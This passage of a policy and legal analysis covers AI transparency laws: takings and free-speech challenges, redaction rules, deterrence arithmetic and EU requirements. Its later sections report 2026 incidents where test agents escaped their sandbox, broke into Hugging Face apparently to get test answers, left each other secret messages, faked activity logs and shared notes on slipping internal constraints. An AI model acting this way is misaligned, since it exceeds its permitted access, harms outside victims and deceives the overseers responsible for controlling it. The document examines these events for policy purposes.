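| How testers got past the safeguards | Others could do the same until the developer fixes the fault | Officials and vetted testers at once; the public after the repair, if the method no longer works elsewhere |
| The design of a new and cheaper test | Competitors could copy it | Officials and auditors who agree to keep it confidential |
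| The fact that the model failed, and how long the repair took | Embarrassment | Everyone |

The NSABB's draft report suggests that research may be dangerous enough to restrict if it could cause substantial harm in the near term, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and someone could misuse it with little further information and readily available skills and materials. A study might warrant restriction without meeting every condition. Lewis and colleagues add the condition that the information would make someone significantly more able to do harm than widely available information already does. Both sources discuss biology, but the same conditions make sense for a flaw in an AI model. Neither embarrassment nor commercial value makes information dangerous, though commercial value may be a good reason to keep it from competitors.

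The people who decide what to withhold often have a stake in the decision. A company that withholds a method as dangerous also keeps it from its rivals, and scientists can gain in the same way. Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair in 2012, later wrote about the botulinum case that impeding competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives is unethical. The researchers who withheld the toxin's sequence may have had no such motive, but few other groups could work on the toxin in the meantime.

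## Can a government make a company publish its secrets?

The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution lets a government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under this rule, which binds the states as well as Congress. A state can therefore force a company to publish a secret if it compensates the company. But disclosure laws seldom set aside money for compensation, so the usual dispute is whether a law takes property. If a court decides that it does, the state may be unable to enforce the law.

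Patents may have less protection than trade secrets. Musser writes that in 2006 a federal appeals court barred constitutional claims from owners whose patents the government had infringed, and that the Supreme Court has since called patents "public franchises". An AI company that keeps its methods secret may therefore have a stronger claim against the government than one that patents them.

### The steps of a takings claim

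A company that objects to a disclosure law first has to show that it owns a trade secret and that the law would reveal it. Many claims could fail at this step. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a specific recipe is easier to claim as a secret than a general description, because a rival can copy the recipe.

The court then considers the total-loss rule, under which a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of property counts as a taking. The rule comes from a 1992 case about land, and judges disagree about whether it applies to anything else. It fits trade secrets awkwardly because publication destroys the secrecy, and with it the legal right, but the company can still use the information.

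If the loss is only partial, the court applies the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city's landmarks law prevented it. The Supreme Court found no taking after weighing three factors:

- The economic impact of the rule, meaning how much value the owner loses.
- The owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations. An owner who invested while the law protected the property has a stronger claim than one who should have expected the rule.
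- The character of the government's action. It helps the owner if the rule resembles a seizure, and it helps the government if the rule serves an important public purpose.

No factor has a fixed weight, so the results are hard to predict. Governments can sometimes take property without paying in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property when protecting public health. Musser thinks a duty to disclose safety tests might fall under these principles, but only a lawsuit could settle it.

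### Pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices

The Supreme Court has considered a taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the federal government and submit its formula and safety data. Congress changed the secrecy rules in 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Rule on secrecy at the time | Result |
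|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | None | No taking, because Monsanto had no promise of secrecy to rely on |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | Officials could not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Disclosure could be a taking |
| After the 1978 amendments | Officials could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No taking, because Monsanto knew the terms |

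In the Court's view, a company that submitted its data after 1978 gave up some secrecy in exchange for the right to sell in the United States. If it valued the secrets more, it could choose to sell only abroad. The 1978 rules still protected manufacturing processes, so Congress had separated information about safety from the methods a rival would most want to copy.

The Court left the pesticide law in place and decided only that Monsanto might be owed compensation for data from the middle period. Hattingh overstated the holding in 2025 by writing that the Court struck down part of the law.

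A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of their products and allowed the state to publish them if that "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, invalidated the law, which gave the companies no way to obtain compensation. According to Musser, no other court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

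The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One applied the total-loss rule, because publishing a secret formula ends all trade secret protection for it. The other thought that rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The companies had long been able to keep their ingredients secret, publication would have made their products much easier to copy, and the state had shown only a possible benefit to health. The first judge's view would require a state to pay whenever it publishes a genuine secret, however dangerous the product, while under the second's, better evidence of a benefit might have saved the law.

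Neither opinion binds courts in California, which must follow the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). That case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports. The agency withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, argued that every use of this exception would be a taking.

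All three judges rejected that claim. The majority doubted that the total-loss rule covered trade secrets at all. It found under *Penn Central* that drug companies should expect disclosure rules because governments have regulated their industry for more than a century. Oregon had also limited trade secret protection in the public interest since 1987. Because PhRMA had challenged the law as a whole, it had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. A company could still sue over a particular secret that Oregon published.

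PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. One question in its petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

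### California's training-data law

The first takings case about AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the statute's 12 topics, which include the data's sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether and why it cleaned it.

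The law applies to companies of any size and to systems released since January 2022. It exempts some security, aircraft and national defence systems, but has no exception for trade secrets. It sets no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state on 29 December 2025. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's lawyers claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. A competitor that learned the sources could acquire the same data. The lawyers also listed precautions such as confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees could see a dataset and for how long.

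The company made both kinds of takings claim. It argued that the law appropriated its right to exclude others, which is the essence of a trade secret. Under *Penn Central*, it argued that it had begun investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and that the disclosures would help rivals more than consumers. It also argued that the law was too vague to follow, since a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages.

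But xAI admitted in a footnote that it had already posted a limited disclosure, which it said revealed no trade secrets. If that disclosure satisfies the law, California has taken nothing, but xAI feared that officials would demand more. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for such general information to qualify as a trade secret. He also doubts xAI's claim about its expectations, because AI regulation was in its infancy when the company began its work and it had little reason to assume that no disclosure rules would follow.

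On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract to succeed. The company had not shown how its data differed from its competitors'. A company can't describe a secret in a public complaint without losing it, but courts can receive such details under seal.

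The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. According to MLex (2026), the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but an injunction requires showing that a win is likely.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that, as of 28 November, the court had not published a decision. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the developers' duty to publish remains in force.

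The Oregon decision helps California less than it may seem. PhRMA had to prove that every disclosure would be a taking, while xAI argues only that AB 2013 takes xAI's secrets. Oregon protects trade secrets unless an official finds a public interest in publishing them, and AB 2013 has no such step. The AI industry also lacks the drug industry's long history of regulation. California's best argument against the takings claim is probably that a general summary needn't contain a secret.

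### The right not to speak

The free-speech claim could affect more laws than the takings claim because it applies even when a company has nothing secret to protect. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, including true things. How strictly courts apply it depends on the kind of statement:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling reason and a rule tightly fitted to it. Few laws pass.
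- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers most commercial speech, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest without going much further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient standard, from a 1985 case called *Zauderer*, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies on a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit applied that standard to a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies. It also accuses California of favouring certain viewpoints, partly because legislators hoped the summaries would help identify biased data. California answers that the summaries are facts about a product. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports a relaxed standard. In Knight Institute's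 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that users need the information to make informed decisions and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit had done in the Oregon case. The majority in that case did not require proof that publishing drug companies' figures would lower prices, only that it would give buyers information they lacked. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this part because he thought making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

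Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the courts chose strict scrutiny for AB 2013. One weakness of the frontier AI laws is that a safety framework may look more like a content-moderation policy than a list of prices, because it contains judgements about which capabilities are dangerous and what precautions are adequate. But a state has a stronger reason to prevent mass deaths than to help consumers compare chatbots.

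Legislators could reduce the risk by having the state publish the information instead of the companies. The Ninth Circuit counted it in Oregon's favour that companies report to the state, which then posts the reports, so companies don't have to deliver the government's message to their customers. AB 2013 and SB 53 instead require developers to publish on their own websites.

### What developers may redact

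Unlike AB 2013, the frontier AI laws let developers withhold trade secrets, which removes most of the takings problem. Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

In September 2025, Hattingh made two criticisms of draft versions of such clauses. The first was that a developer could lawfully withhold facts the public needs to judge a model's safety, because information can be both a genuine trade secret and critical to safety. Outsiders may sometimes even need databases or model weights to assess a risk, and those are among a company's most valuable secrets.

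This criticism still applies to California's law, because legislators enacted the clause without any exception for information the public needs. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps a little, since a developer can't redact the description of a test and then claim that the model passed when it failed. But the ban doesn't require the developer to explain how good the test was.

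His second criticism was that developers could make doubtful redactions that no one would check. Unlike the drafts in three other states, SB 53 gives officials no right to request the full text. It also has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the law and could argue that a redaction was not "necessary", and the duty to keep the full text would preserve the evidence. But officials would first have to suspect a problem from a document with the relevant passage missing, so the criticism still largely applies in California.

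Annual audits make it weaker in Illinois, because a plainly false claim is riskier if the auditor examines redactions. But Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous claims. New York does not require audits.

Hattingh also worries that if states accept every claim of secrecy now, AI companies may persuade courts that they reasonably expected this to continue, and challenge later, stricter laws as takings. A company would have to stretch the precedents to win on that basis, since a clause permitting redactions doesn't promise that the law will never change. But *Reilly* shows that a court can find a reasonable expectation of secrecy without any promise.

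### A secret test procedure

Suppose a developer invents a way to test in an afternoon whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack. The test is as reliable as the usual method, which takes ten specialists a month, and a competitor could reproduce it after reading a one-paragraph description.

The procedure would probably qualify as a trade secret, because competitors who don't know it have to pay for the slower method. The developer must also have protected it, for example with confidentiality agreements and restricted access. If an employee has already described the idea at a public conference, the claim fails. The test's existence and results would be harder to claim as trade secrets, because a competitor can't work out the procedure from a pass rate.

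Under SB 53, the developer could redact the procedure from its framework, including the basic idea behind it, but would have to state that it had removed a description of a test to protect a trade secret. Readers would know that the developer tests whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but they would have to trust that the test works. If they later learned that the test missed an obvious kind of attack, they could not tell whether the developer had known.

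Suppose California repeals the redaction clause and requires developers to publish their test procedures. A developer would argue that publication destroys its property entirely, and the first judge in the *Reilly* majority would have agreed. A California court would more likely follow the Ninth Circuit and apply *Penn Central*. The developer could keep using its test, so it would lose only its advantage over competitors, which might be worth a few months of specialists' pay. The state would have a strong public purpose, because other developers could find faults in the test or adopt it themselves.

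The developer's claim would probably depend most on when it invented the test. If it did so after the repeal, it would have known the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978, and its claim would be weak. If it did so while the clause was in force, it could argue that it had relied on the law. The state could avoid much of this dispute by demanding only the test's error rate, the number of trials and the kinds of attack it doesn't cover. Outsiders could learn a good deal from these without learning how to reproduce the test.

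### Ways to write a stronger law

Hattingh mainly proposes a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information to protect public safety or national security, and the statute could explicitly protect model weights. California already has a similar rule that denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can similarly require disclosure of secret information about storage tanks when it concerns public health or the environment.

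The Oregon case shows that such an exception can survive a challenge to the law as a whole. It also shows that officials may never use the exception, since an agency that expects to be sued over every disclosure has an easy reason not to publish. By December 2023, drug companies had reportedly claimed trade secrecy more than 10,500 times. When the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025, the agency had not published any of the information. The state's lawyer said the lawsuit might have contributed to this.

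Hattingh would therefore add government review of redactions. Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge a claim. The developer could then defend the claim or suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals set out a similar process and let members of the public petition for a challenge. By May 2020, Oregon's agency had received 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports. Reviewing AI frameworks should be easier because there are few large developers, though the attorney general would need staff who understood the tests. Without review, the exception would depend on developers applying it against their own interests.

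A third option is to avoid promising secrecy when companies submit information. Musser takes this idea from *Monsanto*, where the company had no claim for data it had submitted before Congress promised to protect it. Some scholars think the lack of a promise is enough to defeat any takings claim. Others argue that the government can't make companies surrender a constitutional right in return for a licence. California and New York have already done the opposite for summaries of internal use by exempting them from public records laws. A developer would surely compare such an exemption with the pesticide rules of 1972, although it isn't quite a promise that officials will never publish a document. A drawback of offering no protection is that developers that expect publication will put less in their reports.

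The state can also require disclosure in return for a benefit, such as registration or protection from some lawsuits. Monsanto's right to sell pesticides was a benefit of this kind. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest, which it did not regard as a voluntary exchange. But it distinguished raisins from hazardous products, whose sellers may have to disclose safety information. The Ninth Circuit relied on that distinction when it treated access to Oregon's drug market as a benefit. A court would have to decide whether an AI model is more like a hazardous product or an ordinary good.

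This remedy brings disclosure close to licensing. The state can offer permission to operate as a benefit only if it can also withhold it, and Musser's own example is a licence to operate a model. New York's register would become a licence if the state refused to register developers that kept certain secrets, because officials would have to decide whether each developer had disclosed enough to stay in business. Offering protection from lawsuits instead would avoid this, because a company could decline and keep operating, although the companies with the most to hide might be the ones that declined.

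The last remedy is to pay companies for the secrets they must publish. Musser recommends that companies claim this compensation through arbitration, with the courts as a last resort. The pesticide law had such a system, and the Supreme Court required companies to use it before going to court. Compensation is the most direct answer to *Reilly*, because a court is unlikely to strike down a whole statute that offers it.

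A secret would be hard to value because its worth depends on what competitors would have discovered anyway. It is also less clear who should pay than it was under the pesticide law, which made a company pay for an earlier applicant's data if it relied on them to register its own product. If a state publishes an AI developer's test procedure, anyone in the world can use it, so taxpayers would probably have to compensate the developer. That may be acceptable for a single important safety procedure, but training methods or weights could cost far more, and outsiders seldom need either to judge a published test result.

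### Confidential files in Europe

The European Union avoids much of this conflict because, under its AI Act, the most detailed documents go to officials instead of the public. Those officials must protect trade secrets and may request only what they strictly need. Developers that sign the Code of Practice can leave sensitive commercial information out of the safety summaries they publish. A company can still invoke the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the Charter allows laws to regulate the use of property in the general interest. So a European official could read the whole test procedure in the example, while a researcher outside government might learn no more than a reader of the redacted Californian version.

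## Does disclosure change what laboratories do, and in time?

A laboratory can comply fully with a disclosure law without changing what it does or becoming any less dangerous. Disclosure changes conduct only if the information is accurate, someone outside the laboratory understands it, someone is able to act on it, and the laboratory would lose more from the reaction than it gains by carrying on.

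The people who understand a report often can't act on it. An engineer at a rival developer might see that a safety test was too easy but has no power over the company that ran it, while an attorney general who has that power may not see the problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

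A disclosure requirement may also lead a company that expects a bad reaction to fix a fault before it has to report it. This would be the best result, but it is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see it.

### Pollution, drug trials and fracking

Older disclosure laws have had longer to show results. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Congress created this program, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Although the law doesn't require factories to release less, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

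*Pollution as News* (1995), by the economist James Hamilton, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the figures first came out. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Konar and Cohen, found that the 40 companies whose shares had reacted worst later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

The reported fall probably overstates the improvement. The rule applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. A plant also stops reporting a chemical once its use drops below a threshold, even if it still releases some. Bennear (2008) calculated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that government air monitors did not show the large drops in lead and nitric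 acid that companies had reported.

Researchers name a clinical trial's main outcome on a public register in advance because, if they waited for the results, they could emphasise whichever outcome looked best. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large, federally funded heart and lung trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the American register opened, showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole difference, because other things also changed over those decades, including the ordinary care that new treatments were compared with.

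The separate duty to report results has worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under American law. Only 41% had done so within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all.

Fracking resembles AI more closely because companies claim their recipes as trade secrets. Drillers break up rock with water, sand and chemicals, and in 2010 states began requiring them to list the chemicals. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency analysed about 39,000 of these lists. Companies had withheld at least one ingredient as confidential in more than 70% of the lists, but withheld ingredients made up about 11% of all entries. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) later put the share of withheld entries at 16.5%.

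Despite the gaps, the disclosure laws seem to have changed what drillers did. States introduced their rules at different times, and Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) used this to show that water pollution linked to fracking fell after the rules took effect, compared with areas that had no fracking. This is stronger evidence than a national trend, and it suggests that a disclosure law can work despite a fair amount of redaction.

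Trial registration probably offers the most useful lesson for AI. A developer could register its tests and danger thresholds before training a model, which would make them harder to change afterwards. The pollution inventory is a less promising precedent. Thousands of factories reported the same quantities every year, so newspapers could rank them and companies had years to improve their place. Only a few companies train frontier models, they have no common measure of danger to report, and the worst harm might happen before a second report was due. Scientists can also test a river to check whether a driller has become cleaner, but they have no comparable way to check what happens inside an AI company.

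### What AI companies choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their leading models. In 2023, ten developers averaged 37, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The average rose to 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40. Companies revealed least about their training data and the computing power they used.

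Part of that fall reflects a change in the test. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original questions. It also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Harder questions might explain some of Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the new entrants can't.

The differences between companies are more informative than the trend. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, the best scored around 75, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15, with IBM first (Stanford University, 2025). These companies sell similar products in many of the same markets, so the gap suggests that openness was mostly the company's choice. In the 2024 edition, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions while taking part, which shows that asking can help. The next year's results suggest that such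 gains are easy to lose when companies aren't obliged to keep them.

A high score on the index doesn't mean a model is safe, because the index also covers subjects such as economic impact. The 2025 edition came out just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring what the law changes.

### The first year of compliance

So far there is more evidence about what companies write under the new laws than about what they do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, one commitment at a time, to see how much a reader could learn from the developers' own accounts of their changes.

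Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, readers could not tell from the account both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu also applied a looser standard, which accepted any mention of the general type of commitment, and 30% of the changes still failed it.

Across all 12 revisions in the analysis, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. A later version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to historical rates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened"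 its capability levels.

The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. Zhu used a language model to classify most of the changes, and no other person classified them independently. Other models gave similar overall results but often differed on whether a change was announced fully or only in part.

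Zhu's legal argument depends less on these numbers. SB 53 requires a company to explain why its framework changed, but the company can do so without listing what changed. An auditor who sees only the current text will then treat a quietly weakened promise as the standard. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but not of its largest, in which it did not identify 58 of the 86 changes.

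Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The model had reached the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The group said that at this level OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The complaint depended on the framework being public, but a promise that a company writes for itself constrains it only weakly if the company can explain what it meant on the day it releases the model.

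*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found that by March 2026 only a handful of providers had published the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. Three of these were small organisations that emphasised data transparency, and the major providers had not yet published theirs. Providers still had time to publish summaries for older models, and officials could not yet impose fines, so this doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking. The European safety reports are even harder for outsiders to assess, because most of their content goes only to the AI Office.

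Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel through which developers send their incident reports and internal-use summaries. The first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027.

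The most detailed defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It presents the law as a first step and a way to produce evidence for later policy. The paper is not neutral, because the law's approach comes from the expert group that advised Governor Newsom. One author, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives the reports. Even so, the paper concludes that the state must make sure it is told enough about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

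### When concealment pays

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault and considers leaving it out of a report. Let G be the gain from concealment, F the fine and p the chance of getting caught. If the developer keeps the gain either way and thinks only about money, the fine deters it when

p × F > G, or equivalently p > G / F.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq. If concealment is worth $250,000 to a developer, the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If concealment is worth more than $1 million, the fine cannot deter the developer even when detection is certain.

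The gain could easily be larger than that. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If reporting the fault would delay a product by a week and cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, the company gains about $38.5 million by concealing it. The table shows the chance of detection needed at three levels of gain, using the maximum fine for a single violation.

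| Gain from concealment | California: $1 million | New York: $3 million for a repeat violation | EU: 3% of turnover, or $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 25% | 8.3% | 0.04% |
| $2 million | Fine too small | 67% | 0.3% |
| $38.5 million | Fine too small | Fine too small | 6.4% |

A court might count each false document as a separate violation, but with a 50% chance of detection, California would need more than 77 violations to deter the $38.5 million concealment. If exposure would also cost the company $100 million in lost customers, lawsuits and stricter regulation, the chance of detection needed in California falls to about 38%. Most of the deterrence in the state laws therefore has to come from publicity, which depends on someone outside the company finding out.

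In biology, institutions that depend on public money face a heavier penalty. Under the American policy of 2026, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. A university that receives $10 million a year in federal grants would lose $50 million over that period, far more than one project is likely to be worth to it.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows about the fault. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to conceal and has made no false statement. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only when it assesses a risk and the law doesn't set how thorough the assessment must be. Raising the fine could strengthen that incentive.

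### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers.

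| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its role public |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| 10 August | A California official said the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules |
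| 26 August | Outside investigators published their findings |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's own technical report. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also told the FBI by then. So the government first heard of the attack from the victim, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

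Legal deadlines could not have closed that gap, because they start when the developer discovers an incident. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California, two weeks after it told the public. New York's 72-hour limit, which was not yet in force, would have expired on 23 July.

SB 53 apparently did not apply to the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Because nobody had died or been injured, the only category that could apply was the one for models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met every part of that definition, and thought a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to show.

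When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but they came after the state official had given his answer. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to produce such information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before a report is due. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt.

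A broader reporting rule might have helped most in May. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts cite press reports of several warning signs. An agent had reportedly left notes on how others could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and employees struggled to keep up with the volume of data. These are allegations, but they describe the near misses that a reporting system should collect. If the law had required a report within 15 days, even a sign that OpenAI noticed on 31 May would have reached officials by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. Officials would still have needed to recognise its importance and have some power to intervene.

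Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which its agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The Hugging Face attack became public within days largely because the victim was able to detect it and chose to announce it.

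Publicity then had large effects. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded documents, though with little success. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The company, which had opposed SB 1047, also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

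This is good evidence that disclosure can change a developer's conduct, but it is weaker support for disclosure laws. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law, and their attorneys general relied on news reports and on consumer-protection and privacy statutes. Hugging Face and OpenAI published the main facts without an AI law requiring it. The changes may prevent a later, worse incident, but they came too late to help Hugging Face.

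### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders didn't have the most capable model in this case, which is normal in the industry. Developers use a new model themselves while they cut its running costs, improve it for customers and make it refuse harmful requests. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of any public model. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policy, expects the gap to widen as companies give trusted partners early access and delay wider release.

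Federal policy mostly begins when a company prepares to share a model, as the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 does. The order mentions discussions about models "under development" but doesn't make clear whether or when officials can test them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two named models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggested that a successor, which the controls did not mention, finished training later that month. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, may give the government no information about its work.

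State and European laws apply to internal use, but they let developers decide much of what they disclose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that this discretion is especially wide under the California and New York laws. It also notes that the EU's AI Act is not explicit about whether its duties cover internal use, so companies have to look to the Code of Practice for more guidance.

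The America First Policy Institute proposes three ways to close the federal gap:

- Agencies could read the existing order broadly and ask for access to a model as soon as it equals or beats the best other model in the company on the government's classified tests.
- The president could require leading companies to submit such models to agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury.
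- Companies could report on their best internal models regularly, perhaps every month. The reports would cover test scores, the computing power that internal use takes up, and weaknesses in the models and infrastructure.

The institute would apply the same trigger at every stage of a model's development, so that a company could not avoid it by calling a model unfinished or promising not to release that version.

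Reading the order broadly would be quickest, but the scheme would still be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline. Compulsory access would prevent this, but the institute doesn't identify which law would let a president impose it, and the current order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Monthly reports would burden companies less and would go to officials with more technical skill and better access to intelligence than most state agencies have. However, the reports would depend on companies' honesty, and the public probably wouldn't see them.

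Test scores probably would not have given warning of the Hugging Face attack either. A company has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed the threshold, and these agents escaped during that kind of test. A report on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure would have been more useful, if OpenAI had known about them.

### Would a licence have come earlier?

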